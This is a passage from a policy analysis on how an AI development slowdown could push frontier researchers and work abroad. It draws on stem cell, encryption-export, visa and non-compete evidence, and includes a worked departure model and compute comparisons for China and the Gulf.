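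In autumn 2005 Levine surveyed 1,033 stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes, of whom 365 gave usable answers. A similar survey a few months later drew 1,029 usable answers from biomedical researchers in less controversial fields. Among those who ran their own laboratories, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought they would probably leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the others. After allowing for age, tenure and other differences, Levine estimated that a state law restricting stem cell research raised stem cell scientists' likelihood of leaving by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

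California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes another article by Levine on the same surveys, which found that heads of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as their counterparts in other fields to have had a job offer from abroad in the past year. About 12% had received both a foreign and a domestic offer. But universities like to recruit in fashionable fields, so some of these offers would probably have come without the funding rule. Levine also did not count how many offers were accepted.

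The addresses on scientists' published papers are better evidence of who moved. Between 1998 and 2008, they show no lasting rise in moves abroad among people who worked with human embryonic stem cells, only a brief jump in 2003 that may have been chance. Moves within the United States changed more clearly. Among scientists in this field who moved to a new city, the share choosing California rose from roughly 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, after the state's voters approved about $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004. Some of those who chose California might have gone abroad if no state had offered to replace the federal money. During a voluntary pause, a lab that had not paused could attract researchers in the same way.

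American research suffered even though few people emigrated. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect on research by counting later papers that cited 16 early publications on human embryonic stem cells. To estimate what would have happened without the funding rule, they did the same for 51 early publications on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, and both had spread abroad at a similar rate, but the rule affected only stem cells. If American citations fell behind foreign ones in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the rule was the likely cause.

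In 2002 and 2003, American work building on the stem cell papers was almost 59% below the level expected from the comparison. The shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Much of the recovery came from two groups. Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost fully, apparently by finding other funding. Americans who wrote papers with foreign partners also lost less than those who worked only with other Americans. Furman and colleagues suggest that collaborating with people in more permissive countries helped researchers stay in the field. An AI researcher in San Francisco might similarly help a London team without emigrating, unless the law forbade her to contribute from the United States.

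#### Considering, applying and moving in 2025 and 2026

The federal government cut funding for many more scientists in 2025. Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad* reports that the National Science Foundation ended about $1 billion in grants and the National Institutes of Health cancelled more than $1.8 billion. Courts and Congress blocked or reversed some of the cuts. By early 2026, more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science and related fields had lost or left federal jobs.

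Reports of a brain drain often combine figures for people who considered leaving, people who applied for jobs abroad and people who left. The largest figures are for those who considered it. In a March 2025 poll of readers by the journal Nature, about 1,200 American researchers, three quarters of those who answered, said they were considering a move abroad. Among doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, 803 of 1,030 were considering it. The true share among all American scientists was probably lower, because readers chose whether to take part and those worried about their careers had more reason to do so.

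Applications also rose, but less sharply. US scientists submitted 32% more applications for posts abroad on Nature's jobs board in the first quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024. Aix-Marseille University in France received 298 applications that spring for about 20 posts aimed at scientists in the United States. These totals can count one person several times, since someone serious about leaving usually applies to more than one place.

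Far fewer moves have been confirmed. The Association of American Universities' *Resources on American Researchers Leaving the United States* (2026) lists a February Nature report that dozens of researchers would move from the United States to France, along with reports about individuals, including two Nobel-winning economists who left for Zurich and a battery scientist bound for Singapore. Scientific American interviewed Kenneth Long, a physicist who moved to France in February for a permanent post with money to hire a student and a postdoctoral researcher. These examples are not a national count, but the United States had about two million researchers in 2022, so even 400 departures would be one in 5,000.

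A shortage of places abroad is part of the reason more American researchers didn't leave. The pilot of the European Union's main recruitment programme will fund only hundreds of researchers, from any country, so many Americans who stayed may have wanted to go. AI researchers would face a similar limit if foreign labs had few vacancies or too few chips, but a company that badly wanted a particular researcher could create a job for her within a week.

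### When firms moved the work

For most of the 1990s, American companies could sell strong encryption freely at home but generally needed a licence to export it. They couldn't avoid the rule by having their engineers help a foreign developer, because the controls also covered technical assistance from Americans. The controls didn't apply to foreigners who worked abroad with their own code.

RSA Data Security, a Californian company that sold encryption tools to other software makers, took advantage of this. In January 1999 it announced the first product from a new subsidiary in Brisbane. Two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, had developed it from a free program they had written to protect web traffic. Hale and Dorr's *RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy* describes how the law firm worked with the Commerce Department to set up the subsidiary. Bellovin (1999), in *RSA's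 Australian deal*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the department required RSA to use no American technology or staff in making the product.

RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, said the company had to move production offshore to compete with foreign rivals, according to Tech Monitor. Sun Microsystems and other American firms had already used foreign developers in much the same way.

RSA kept its staff in California and hired Australians to do the work that its own people could not lawfully export, so no American engineer had to emigrate. An AI lab could try this if US law bound Americans everywhere but did not cover controlled affiliates. It could set up a London subsidiary, hire only non-US persons and keep its American staff out of the project. The subsidiary would start at a disadvantage if the law also barred the parent from sending its code and training methods, whereas RSA was lucky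 enough to find two people who had already built most of what it needed.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) surveyed encryption products made outside the United States and found that development was growing and spreading to more countries. American export controls gave foreign firms an opening, but demand for encryption would have risen without them because the internet was growing quickly. The survey therefore can't separate work that the controls pushed abroad from work that would have started there anyway.

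Soon after RSA's move, the United States loosened its controls, simplifying encryption exports on 14 January 2000 (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, 2001). Companies had long argued that the rules sent business to foreign competitors, and RSA's Brisbane office was a good example. AI companies could make the same argument against a US limit if their competitors abroad kept working. A limit shared by other countries could weaken that argument. Bellovin noted that a then-recent agreement among exporting countries might lead Australia to regulate encryption too, which could have closed RSA's new route.

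#### Jobs abroad for each refused visa

Evidence on visas covers many more firms. The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreign graduate for a specialised job, usually for up to six years. In 2004 the annual cap on new H-1B visas for private companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000, but universities and non-profit research institutes were exempt. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) matched visa records with confidential government data on the foreign affiliates of American multinationals.

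Companies must file a separate application before requesting a visa, so Glennon could compare how many foreign workers each firm wanted with how many visas it got. In one test, Glennon compared firms that depended heavily on these visas with other firms, before and after the cap fell. In another, Glennon used years in which companies requested more visas than the cap allowed and officials held a lottery. Some firms then lost more workers than others by chance, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the visa limit from that of a firm's own plans.

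In both tests, firms that could not get visas employed more people at their existing foreign affiliates and opened affiliates in new countries. Most of the growth was in Canada, India and China, and the effect was largest for research-intensive jobs. After the visa cap fell, visa-dependent firms increased their foreign employment by 27% more than less dependent firms did, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020).

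For every ten visa refusals, the average multinational hired about four people abroad, while the most international firms hired nine. The leading AI labs have foreign offices, so they would probably respond to a territorial limit more like those most international firms.

Still, Glennon counted jobs, and many of the people who filled them may never have lived in the United States. The visa cap also left the work legal there, so a firm could hire an American instead, whereas a company facing a ban on certain training would have to move the work or give it up.

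### When crossing a state line was enough

Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905. In 1985 its legislature repealed the ban by accident while reforming antitrust law. Many employers had probably asked staff to sign these clauses even though they were void, as Californian firms often do, and the repeal made existing clauses enforceable. Two years later the legislature required non-competes to be reasonable, but it did not bring back the ban.

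*Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) used the mistake to test whether enforceable non-competes drive skilled people away. It traced inventors through US patents, which list each inventor's employer and home town. If an inventor had one patent in Michigan and the next at a new employer in California, for example, the study counted a move. It compared Michigan with ten states that limited non-competes throughout the period, including California and Washington. The main sample held 23,351 patents from 1975 to 1996, all by inventors who were active before the change.

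In Michigan, the share of patents that revealed a move to one of those ten states rose from 0.24% before 1985 to 0.32% afterwards, while in the comparison states it fell from 0.20% to 0.13%. Relative to the comparison states, Michigan's rate about doubled. The effect remained when Marx and colleagues left out moves to California, whose weather and technology industry might have attracted people anyway. When they ran the same test on neighbouring Ohio, where the law had not changed, they found no clear effect. Moves from Michigan to states that did enforce non-competes became less common, which also suggests that inventors were avoiding the clauses and not just leaving a declining state.

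Departures rose most among the most valuable inventors. Among inventors whose patents were cited more than the median, the rate of departure from Michigan rose by 187% relative to the comparison states, compared with 46% for the rest. The difference was even larger between inventors with many collaborators and those with few.

Most of Michigan's inventors evidently stayed, though these percentages can make the move out of state sound bigger than it was. Even after the change, only about one patent in 300 showed that an inventor had moved to a state that did not enforce non-competes. That isn't an annual departure rate, since an inventor may file several patents in a year or none for several years, and the method misses people who stopped patenting after they moved.

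An inventor who left Michigan for California needed neither a visa nor a new language. A researcher who left California for London would usually need a visa, so the inventor's move may be more comparable to one between EU countries. But a non-compete soon expires, while a ban on frontier training could prevent her from doing that work for any employer in the country for much longer. She would have more reason to move than the inventors had, but she would also give up more by moving.

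Sometimes an employer can arrange most of a worker's move. Marx and colleagues describe an engineer in New York whose old firm threatened to enforce his non-compete when he accepted a job at a nearby competitor. The competitor offered him the same job at its California office, and he went. An AI company with offices both inside and outside the legal reach of a slowdown could easily make the same kind of offer.

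### What AI researchers said about moving

Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) surveyed AI researchers about where they might move in *Skilled and Mobile*. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences, and 524 completed the survey in September and October 2019. Respondents selected from a list the countries to which they thought they had more than a 25% chance of moving within three years.

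In the same survey, according to *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the United States was the most popular answer, chosen by 58% of respondents who lived elsewhere. Britain followed with 35%, Canada with 28%, Switzerland with 25% and France with 16%. Only 10% chose China.

A respondent who chose a country was not necessarily planning to go there. If everyone who chose the United States had exactly a 25% chance of moving there, 14.5% of researchers living elsewhere would have arrived within three years:

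0.58 × 0.25 = 0.145

The same calculation gives almost 9% for Britain and 2.5% for China. The actual chances may have been higher, since respondents could choose a country only if they put their chance of moving there above 25%. But people are often wrong about their own plans, and these figures don't show anyone actually moving.

For an American slowdown, the 209 respondents who already lived in the United States matter more. Of these, 37% thought they were unlikely to move to any other country, compared with between 14% and 23% in most other countries with many respondents. The other 63% could see themselves leaving, even though American labs were then free to do any research they liked. By the same calculation, about 16% would have left within three years. In the Carnegie sample of Chinese-born researchers, only 13 of 100 left the United States in six years. That sample covers a different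 group, but its lower rate is a reason to treat the survey answers as an upper estimate of how many people would actually move.

Work mattered most to respondents when they thought about moving. Professional opportunities were important to 91%, lifestyle and culture to 79%, the political climate to 66% and personal relations to 60%. Fewer than half chose ease of immigration. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite an earlier survey, with similar results, of people with American AI doctorates who had left the country. In that survey, 58% named jobs abroad as highly relevant to their decision, 57% named family and friends, and 33% named the US immigration system. A ban on frontier work would remove one of America's main attractions, but it wouldn't change where people's families and friends live.

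China scored low overall, but about half of the respondents with a first degree from China thought they might move there, compared with about 5% of respondents from other countries. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* describes the same pattern among biomedical scientists in the United States. Those who found China appealing were mostly members of the Chinese diaspora.

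The survey is now seven years old and predates ChatGPT by three years. At the time, multimillion-dollar pay packages were rare and Chinese labs were further from the frontier. Its sample was conference authors, many of them academics, and it included no questions about a slowdown. Nature's 2025 poll is more recent but covered scientists of every kind. Both included questions about moving abroad in general, but not about whether people would still go if they had to give up unvested shares or risk prosecution at home.

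### How far these cases apply to AI

A limit on funding is weaker than a ban, so stem cell scientists could stay in America and look for other money, and many did. The low number who went abroad is therefore useful evidence about a voluntary pause but not about a US statute. People may respond very differently if they have to leave the country to stay in their field. They may also stop the work, as some Americans at Chinese chip companies did after the October 2022 rule.

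Most of the earlier work needed little computing power. Young and Hudson could write encryption software on ordinary machines, and a stem cell scientist could use a foreign partner's laboratory. An AI company would have to find both chips and staff for its foreign office to move its largest training runs there, so RSA's example applies better to work on small models.

Michigan's percentages would be misleading if applied to frontier AI researchers. Michigan lost a small share of a large group of inventors, and the state's industry carried on. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have 5,000 technical staff, so a 1% loss would be only 50 people, and their importance would depend almost entirely on who they were. Labs could also pay for visas, lawyers and new homes, which few universities can do for a postdoctoral researcher.

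In both the stem cell and non-compete studies, highly capable people had more ways around a restriction. Michigan's best inventors left the state more readily than others, while scientists at the best American universities stayed and found new funding. Both groups seem to have chosen the easiest lawful way to continue their work. Leading AI researchers would probably do the same, joining a rival lab in San Francisco during a voluntary pause and considering London if a US statute closed every American lab.

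Work can move abroad without the people who used to do it, and this finding seems the most likely to hold for AI. Software companies hired foreign developers, multinationals hired at foreign affiliates, and stem cell scientists worked with foreign partners. The studies used different methods and covered different fields, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on the details of any one study. Under a territorial limit, a count of researchers who emigrated from California would miss a new team in Toronto whose members had never worked in California.

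Researchers facing an AI slowdown also seem likely to favor a nearby place where their work is legal, since California attracted both stem cell scientists and Michigan's inventors. The AI survey found directly that China had limited appeal to people without ties there, and this seems likely to remain true in a slowdown.

It is harder to infer from these cases how quickly AI researchers and firms would respond. American stem cell research took about six years to recover, and companies need time to open offices and hire. A one-year AI pause might end before most of that happened. But the large labs already have foreign offices, and a researcher with a standing offer could leave within weeks.

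## A worked comparison of departures under each rule

The earlier restrictions don't provide a figure for how many frontier researchers would leave under each form of slowdown, so this section uses a hypothetical workforce, with starting numbers that are all assumed, to show how the forms differ.

Suppose 1,000 researchers in the United States do the restricted work. Of these, 600 are citizens or permanent residents and 400 hold temporary visas. If the rules block no destination, 400 of the 1,000 leave their labs. Of those who leave, 250 go to startups, 80 to foreign offices of US firms, 50 to labs in allied countries, and 20 to Chinese or Gulf employers.

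Suppose also that the exits always rank in that order. When a law closes an exit, half of the people bound for it take the next one and the other half stay at their labs. Citizens and visa holders make the same choices unless a rule treats them differently, so 40% of the people at each exit hold visas.

### Closing one exit at a time

A voluntary pause closes none of the four exits, so all 400 leave. The 80 who go to foreign offices choose firms that have not paused.

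A territorial limit closes the startups. Of the 250 people bound for them, 125 stay and 125 go to foreign offices, which now receive 205 people. The total is:

205 + 50 + 20 = 275

If the law also covers controlled affiliates, the foreign offices close too. Half of the 205 go on to allied labs, which then receive 152.5 people:

152.5 + 20 = 172.5

An allied restriction closes those labs as well. Half of the 152.5 go on to Chinese or Gulf employers:

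76.25 + 20 = 96.25

Finally, the United States adds a nationality rule, and all 600 citizens and permanent residents obey it. Only visa holders still leave, and they number 40% of 96.25, or 38.5. The table rounds these results to whole people.

| Rule | US startups | Foreign offices of US firms | Allied labs | Chinese or Gulf employers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | 250 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 400 |
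| Territorial limit | 0 | 205 | 50 | 20 | 275 |
| Territorial limit that covers controlled affiliates | 0 | 0 | 153 | 20 | 173 |
| Allied restriction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| Allied restriction with a US nationality rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 39 |

Each time the law reaches further, fewer people leave in total, but more of them may go to the closest alternative it doesn't cover. Chinese and Gulf employers gain no additional researchers under the first two laws, but they receive almost five times as many as before once the allies join. A government that mainly wants to slow AI development would probably still prefer the allied restriction, since 904 of the 1,000 researchers stop the restricted work, but one that mainly wants to keep researchers away from China might not.

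The rules also differ in how many of the departing researchers emigrate. Under the voluntary pause, 250 of the 400 only change employer within the United States, so at most 150 emigrate. A territorial limit raises that number to 275, the most of any rule in the table, although it looks only modestly stricter than a pledge.

The United States could also adopt a nationality rule without its allies. If it combined that rule with the limit on controlled affiliates, only visa holders could take the jobs abroad. Sixty-nine would leave, 61 for allied labs and eight for Chinese or Gulf employers. Fewer people would go to China and the Gulf than under the allied restriction, even if the nationality rule were added to that restriction. But the allied labs would keep working, with 61 more staff, and the example doesn't count that work.

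### If fewer people move on

The assumption that half of the people move on matters a great deal. If *p* is the share who take the next exit each time one closes, the number who reach Chinese or Gulf employers under the allied restriction is:

20 + 50*p* + 80*p*² + 250*p*³

With *p* at one half, the four terms are 20, 25, 20 and about 31. The fourth term is the number of people who wanted to join an American startup but ended up in Beijing or Abu Dhabi after three exits had closed. That number seems too high, given how little China appealed to surveyed researchers without ties there.

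Moving from a Californian lab to London is also a smaller step than moving from London to Beijing. Suppose half of the researchers still move on at the first two closures, but only one in ten does at the last. Then 15 of the 153 bound for allied labs go on, and Chinese or Gulf employers receive 35 people in all, or 14 if the nationality rule applies. The lower rate at the last closure alone prevents about 61 moves, slightly more than the 58 that the nationality rule prevents in the original example.

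If only one in ten moved on at every closure, the last exit would receive 26 people, or 10 with the nationality rule. The territorial limit would then lead to 175 departures instead of 275. The direction of the results stays the same in every version, but Chinese and Gulf employers gain 76 researchers from the wider laws in the first version and only 6 in the last.

### Who holds which status

The split of 600 and 400 is hard to check because US labs do not appear to publish the citizenship or visa status of their researchers. In October, Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that the government might take visa action against its staff because of the company's views on AI policy. But the filing doesn't give the number of people this could affect, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026).

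Government visa records give only partial counts. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that officials approved H-1B visas for 219 people at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Meta received about 6,300 approvals in 2025, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), but that figure covers the whole company, most of which does no frontier research. These counts also leave out people on other visas. Prominent researchers often use the O-1, which is for people of extraordinary ability, and recent graduates can work for a time on student visas.

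Data on education cover more researchers but don't show their legal status. In the 2019 sample that Sheehan and Zhuang used, 31% of the researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India. MacroPolo put the Chinese share at 38% in 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports a rise of four points by 2025, which would make it about 42%.

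Frontier teams may include even more immigrants. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Labs in 2025, all 11 researchers it named as joining were immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). According to a leaked list of the wider team, 75% were first-generation immigrants (Neowin, *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*).

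Many of these immigrants must be citizens or permanent residents by now. *Voices of Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports a survey in which about 74% of foreign-born graduates of top American AI doctoral programmes planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship once eligible. If three quarters of a lab's researchers were immigrants and 74% of those had obtained either status, about 20% of its researchers would still hold temporary visas. At the other extreme, if everyone with a foreign first degree held one, the share would be 69%.

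If those shares replaced the assumed 40%, the last row of the table would be 19 or 66 people instead of 39. The assumed split lies well inside that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it. The count also depends on the wording of the law. If 200 of the 600 were permanent residents and the rule bound only citizens, 58 people would be free to go.

#### If visa holders are likelier to choose China

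So far the example has assumed that visa holders and citizens are equally likely to choose each exit, which is probably wrong for China. The US limits green cards by country of birth, and many people born in China and India wait years for one, so Chinese citizens are likely to be overrepresented among visa holders. They are also the most likely to have parents or old classmates in China.

Suppose the last exit still receives 96 people, but each visa holder is three times as likely to be among them as each citizen or permanent resident. Visa holders then make up two thirds of the group:

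(400 × 3) ÷ (400 × 3 + 600) = 2/3

The nationality rule now leaves 64 people free to go instead of 39. If only one in ten moves on at the last closure, the figure is about 24 instead of 14. In the extreme case where everyone going to China holds a visa, the rule stops nobody.

Immigration law could also send visa holders abroad before any other option closes. A visa holder can't join a startup unless it sponsors her. Rahman reports that the Trump administration has proposed charging $103,265 for some H-1B petitions and ending the 60-day period that foreign workers have to find another job. A large lab can afford such a fee more easily than a new company.

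Immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 US companies on a Forbes list of top AI startups, according to Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025). But the count includes founders who were already US citizens, such as Elon Musk at OpenAI, so it shows little about what someone on an H-1B could do during a six-month pause.

### How much computing each exit offers

In the table, a researcher who reaches London and one who reaches Beijing count as equally able to continue frontier work. Their actual ability to continue depends largely on the chips their new employers have and on how much computing power the work now needs.

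The amount seems to be smaller than outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

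The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed that one used about 3 × 10^26.

The $2 billion that Mira Murati raised would pay for 14 training runs of 10^26 operations each at the rental price used earlier. A well-funded startup could therefore train a model close to the frontier during a voluntary pause, if it knew how. It would also need computing power for the experiments before a successful run, which can use far more than the run itself.

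Foreign offices and allied labs are harder to judge. Under a territorial limit that also covers computers, they could not use American data centres, including the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and would have to rent or build elsewhere. A large US firm could afford that, but an independent lab in London or Toronto might not find enough chips.

#### China and the Gulf

China's best-documented large site is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used the size and number of cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power each building could draw, then estimated which Huawei chips would fill it. Their estimate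 is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Seven percent sounds crippling, but Kaplan's disclosure makes it less so. If Huawei's chips ran as efficiently in training as H100s do, Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks:

10^26 ÷ (81,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days

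Colossus 2 would need less than three days. Given the range in the estimate, Horinger would need about 20 to 80 days, and a run as large as Nesov's guess would take three times as long. So a Chinese lab with the whole site to itself could probably train a model on the scale of most of this year's Claude models. It could make far fewer attempts than an American competitor, and each mistake would set it back by weeks.

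The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, when Colossus 2 should still be far ahead. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors.

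Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. In October ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site, relayed a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That would be many times what Horinger holds. But the forecast predates the November rule that requires licences for much of this business. A researcher who joined a Chinese lab for its rented chips would be relying on Washington not to restrict them.

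The Gulf looks better supplied with chips than you would expect from its past models. G42 may buy 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the rate Cottier and Bye use for Nvidia's B300, the full order would equal 87,500 H100s, slightly more than their central estimate for Horinger. A team in Abu Dhabi could then complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days, unless Washington made the licence conditional on a training limit.

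### What a few people can carry

Two readings of this evidence lead to very different views of the 96 people in the table.

If better methods explain recent progress, a few people can take most of the important knowledge with them. Someone who knows those methods can give a lab gains that would otherwise require many more chips. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Yet their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to reinforcement learning, and a researcher who had designed that training could explain a good deal of it to new colleagues.

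Anthropic evidently thinks such knowledge is worth protecting. It gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the cuts targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may be overcautious about its secrets, but many of its researchers presumably know the information it removed.

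How much hardware those secrets could replace is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by several times a year, but the estimates it collects range from 1.1 times to 300 times. If the true figure were three, a lab would need methods about two years and five months ahead of its rival's to make up for the rival having 14 times as much computing power. If it were ten, the lab would need a lead of about 14 months. A researcher who has just left a leading lab might bring some of that lead with her, but her knowledge would lose value as both her old lab and her new one improved their methods.

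On the second reading, people achieve little without chips and colleagues. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work. He uses a simple model, due to Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress in AI software is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

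By this formula, a team that moved to a lab with a fourteenth of the computing power would work at about 30% of its old speed. New arrivals would also increase a large lab's speed by a smaller percentage than they increase its staff. If all 96 joined one Chinese lab that already had 500 equally good researchers and no spare chips, the lab would progress about 10% faster. If only the 39 who remain under the nationality rule joined, it would progress about 4% faster.

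Some methods a researcher brings to a smaller lab may not work well there. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements bring little benefit in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

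She would also lose her old lab's unreleased models, which now do part of the research. The formula counts them as research labour. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks progress could accelerate as AI takes on more of this work, even if training runs hardly grow. Someone who leaves Anthropic for Beijing would still have AI models to help with research, but weaker ones.

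The formula counts each newcomer only as added labor, so it misses what worries people about departures. If one engineer brought a method that halved the computing a run needed, the run at Horinger would take 18 days instead of 36, whether she came alone or with 95 others. The first reading therefore seems stronger for a Chinese lab that already has a capable team and enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations, while the second better fits a new startup or a small lab in an allied country.

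Where the 96 went would matter too. About a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pretraining, so an even spread would give each about eight newcomers, or fewer if some chose the Gulf. Eight people from different American labs might each know a useful trick, but a complete training team that moved as a group would know how its methods fit together and could start work without first teaching them to anyone.
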